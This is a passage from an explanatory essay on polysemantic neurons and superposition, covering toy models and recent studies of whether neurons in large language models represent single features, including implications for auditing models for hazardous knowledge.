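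Width did matter for the rest of the layer. Starting from negative biases gave a slightly lower loss than starting from biases around zero when the layer had more than 512 neurons, but a slightly higher loss when it had 256 to 512. The higher loss is expected if sharing neurons helps when there are too few for each feature to have its own.

But sparsity had nearly the opposite effect from the one it had in the five-neuron model. Monosemantic neurons were most common at a density of about 1/32 and had almost disappeared at 1/4, when an average of 128 features were active in 64 input dimensions. The two results are compatible because the inputs differ. In the five-neuron model, the features are separate in the input, and those that are often active together interfere if they share a neuron. Here the features are already mixed in the input, and when too many are active at once, no neuron can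 reliably pick out a single one. A layer's sparsity alone therefore doesn't predict how polysemantic its neurons will be.

The loss does not always stay the same, either. When the task was to output absolute values, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss. They were also harder to obtain, because negative starting biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or a slower decay.

### Sharing by accident

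*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that features can also end up on the same neuron by chance, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Its main example resembles the output-ReLU model, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty on the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty is lowest when each feature uses a single neuron, so it creates a privileged basis.

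Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. During training, the reconstruction error makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all at the same rate. Each feature's largest weight therefore tends to survive, and the others go to zero. With m neurons, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the features form an antipodal pair, and the output ReLU can separate them.

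For n features and m neurons, this predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with the formula. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature. Lecomte's team also found that noise in the neurons can produce the same kind of sharing between features.

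These experiments used inputs with only one active feature at a time, so an antipodal pair never caused an error that training would correct by separating the two features. If features were independent and equally important, each active with probability p, a pair would add p²/3 to the expected loss, which is negligible at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.3. Accidental pairs should therefore persist most among rare features. The mechanism also depends on the hidden layer having no ReLU, since a single ReLU neuron cannot represent an antipodal pair.

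## What the split implies for reading neurons in real models

If trained networks behave like the toy ones, common and important features should tend to have their own neurons, while rare and unimportant features share neurons. A single layer should then contain both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues noted that this fits three earlier observations. Real layers do mix monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and so rarer. Transformers have their neurons in MLP layers, and the first of these is often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because it may have to separate the possible meanings of a word fragment, each of which would be rare.

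This is weak evidence, because the researchers knew all of it before they built the toy models. The two trends also run in opposite directions, since mixed neurons become more common with depth in the vision model but are most extreme in the earliest layers of the language models. Sparsity can explain both if features become rarer with depth in the vision model and start out rare in the language models, but nobody had measured how rare the features were in either.

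The InceptionV1 observation has since come into doubt. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now attributes the messy late layers to architectural problems. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If rare features had forced neurons to represent several features each in the original network, they should have done the same in the changed one. Cammarata also withdraws the car example from *Zoom In*, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as easy to interpret.

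He also found that smaller versions of the network have coarser neurons rather than more arbitrary ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The toy models could not have shown this because their features are independent, so no two are similar enough to merge into a broader category.

### An early test in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for both kinds of neuron in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 features, the researchers collected text with and without the feature and trained a classifier, or probe, to tell the two apart using at most k neurons. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature.

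*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* proposed that features describing a whole passage, such as its language, would have dedicated neurons, because these features seem important enough to justify using a whole neuron. Its probes found neurons like this. One responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, and another responds to French. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2 per cent.

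Compound words gave the opposite result. The researchers probed for 21 of them, including "social security". Many single neurons seemed to pick out one phrase almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, much as a combination of shared neurons identifies a feature in the toy network.

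This is better evidence than the earlier observations, because the guess about passage-level features came before the search. But Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how common or important the features were, and there is another reason for compound words to share neurons. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given position in a text, so the features for two phrases are never active together there, however common the phrases are.

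The weights are also hard to interpret. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues expected this pattern if many phrases share neurons. In the toy network of Jermyn and colleagues, however, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases, so a negative bias is not a reliable sign of sharing.

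Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that the French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and that ruling out a very rare second feature is extremely difficult. They also noted that a feature that needs several neurons may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could recognise a living female soccer player with one neuron each for living people, women and soccer. Every feature in their study was either present or absent, and they were not confident that their results would carry over to continuous features. The features in the toy models are continuous, so a shared code there has to convey how strong a feature is as well as which one is active.

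### What the strongest activations leave out

Like some neurons in the absolute-value model, a neuron in a real model can seem to respond to a single feature if you examine only its strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues found one that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

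Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested for this more systematically by comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of rarely active units. A unit scored well if the texts that activated it were easy to distinguish from texts that activated other units. On their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

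We can learn little about a neuron from its top examples alone, even when they are coherent. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which random directions in a layer had coherent top examples about as often as neurons did.

Weak activations may matter little on average. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these subnetworks to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations when explaining typical behaviour, but an average loss can hide large effects on rare tokens. If removing weak activations doubled the loss on one token in 100,000, and all tokens had similar losses to begin with,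 the average would rise by only 0.001 per cent.

### Features missing from a list of neurons

Rare features matter most when the aim is to show that something is absent from a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that behavioural tests can confirm a capability but cannot establish its absence, so verifying absence is one of the tasks that call for looking inside the model. Suppose an auditor labels every monosemantic neuron in a model and finds none related to making a nerve agent. In the five-neuron toy network, the monosemantic neurons covered only the most important features, and none of these neurons remained once the features were rare enough. Dangerous technical knowledge is probably rare in training data, so if the toy result carries over to real models, it is the kind of feature the auditor's list would miss.

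This problem helped motivate sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An autoencoder could in principle represent each of these with a separate unit.

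InceptionV1's well-known curve detector neurons do not cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders fill gaps with additional curve detectors that are not apparent from individual neurons. Curves are common in photographs, so rarity is evidently not the only reason a feature can be missing from a list of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a much larger gap for rare phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they selected the neuron or transcoder feature that best predicted the phrase, then looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. Yet the selected neurons detected the phrases very well by the usual measure, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. A researcher who already has a phrase in mind can therefore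 find a neuron that predicts it, but would almost never discover from the neurons' top examples that the model recognises the phrase.

Sampling more random text is a slow way to find examples of a rare feature. If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example.

Neurons are better suited to showing that something is present. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Using these neurons, the researchers concluded that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

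Failing to find a feature with a sparse autoencoder also does not prove that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, let alone all of them.

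### Small circuits of neurons

In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few units they needed to explain Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the others at their average values. The kept units form a faithful circuit if the model keeps its preference for the correct verb.

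Earlier studies often used the outputs of MLP layers when comparing neurons with sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the nonlinear function, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs. They suggest that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. With a better method of ranking units, they needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness, which is comparable to circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

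But the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. In the five-neuron toy network at a density of 0.04, every feature uses two neurons. An experimenter could trace one feature to its two neurons, remove the other three and still recover the feature, even though each of the two also serves three other features. The verb experiment likewise cannot show whether its neurons serve other features, because it tests them only on sentences about verb agreement.

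Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of 13 publicly available transcoders. Some features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up between 58 and 83 per cent of all feature activations. In early layers of two models they examined, the share was close to zero. The copies tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder, while the other features varied more.

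On average, the neuron copies were active more than ten times as often as the other features. This looks like the split in the toy models, with common features on their own neurons and rare ones elsewhere. But the copies might also be active often because their neurons serve several features, since such a neuron is active whenever any one of those features is. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the neuron may have been responding to other things as well.

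Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for circuits without choosing a task first. They used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influenced predictions together, then tested these groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction, and if keeping it but removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction unchanged. For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for randomly formed groups.

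One group has six neurons, which promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept these six, plus four neurons that are nearly always influential, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Predictions hardly changed. Within this reduced network, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing several did. As Shilov and colleagues note, a group can be necessary without any single member being necessary, so the result does not show that each neuron has a distinct job.

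### How clean the neurons are

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata credits newer models and better tools for the difference, but warns that his figure depends on how much weak activations count and on what qualifies as a single job.

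Tigges and colleagues likewise found that most neurons have either a single mode of use or one mode with by far the largest effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name John in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This low rate is harder to reconcile with superposition than a small circuit is, because a shared neuron in the hidden-ReLU model affects the outputs of all its features whenever it is active. The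 result depends on how completely their tool captures a neuron's output.

The finding that models can do without most of their weak activations is less of a challenge, because superposition also works best when few features are active. The absolute-value model's neurons were most polysemantic at the lowest density.

How far that finding extends is also uncertain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. Part of the apparent cleanness may therefore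 come from which tokens reach a neuron. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

### Other reasons for a mixed neuron

Rotated features and chance overlaps at initialisation can also produce mixed neurons, even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. If the overlap is an accident of training, another training run or a better architecture might remove it without a tradeoff. If the layer has too few dimensions, separating the features would mean giving some of them up or making the layer wider.

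It is also unclear what should count as two features. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron may respond to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside simply because it detects the word. Common measures count this as two concepts in one neuron. Using 407 words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that neuron activations consistently overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

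Among inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. But correcting for word detectors reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, an estimate Ait Hou and Hwa call conservative. Word detectors therefore inflate the count of polysemantic neurons but don't account for most of it. Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem, since 18 to 36 per cent of the active features Ait Hou and Hwa examined also failed to distinguish a word's senses.

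Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons coming to detect related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its inputs unrelated. The toy models avoid this ambiguity because each feature is a separate coordinate of the input.

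### Estimating importance and sparsity

To test the toy prediction directly, researchers would need to know how common and how important each feature in a real model is. They can measure frequency by counting how often a sparse autoencoder or transcoder feature is active, but the count depends on the dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary may split one common feature into several rarer ones.

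A feature's importance is harder to estimate. Removing a neuron and measuring the change in loss shows how much the model depends on that neuron, which can be very different from how much it depends on the feature. Removing any one neuron in the "an" group barely changes the loss, although choosing a suitable word after "an" clearly matters.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that frequent computations with precise answers, such as grammatical agreement, may justify a small dedicated group of neurons. Grammar accounts for only 2.9 per cent of the groups they classified but 15.3 per cent of the prompts those groups explain. But they did not test the idea, and their method finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones.

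Capacity is similarly difficult to measure in trained networks. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Bereska and colleagues that estimates the number of effective features per neuron from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. This quantity differs from the capacity in the toy models, and any errors the autoencoder makes in identifying features carry over to the estimate.

Elhage and colleagues made a prediction that may be testable without estimating every feature. They expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, where extra neurons add little computation because most of them do not run on a given token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. In the phrase experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski, neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases, compared with almost none in dense models, which run all their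 neurons on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the mixture-of-experts model's larger number of neurons. Cammarata, however, found mixture-of-experts and dense models about equally clean.
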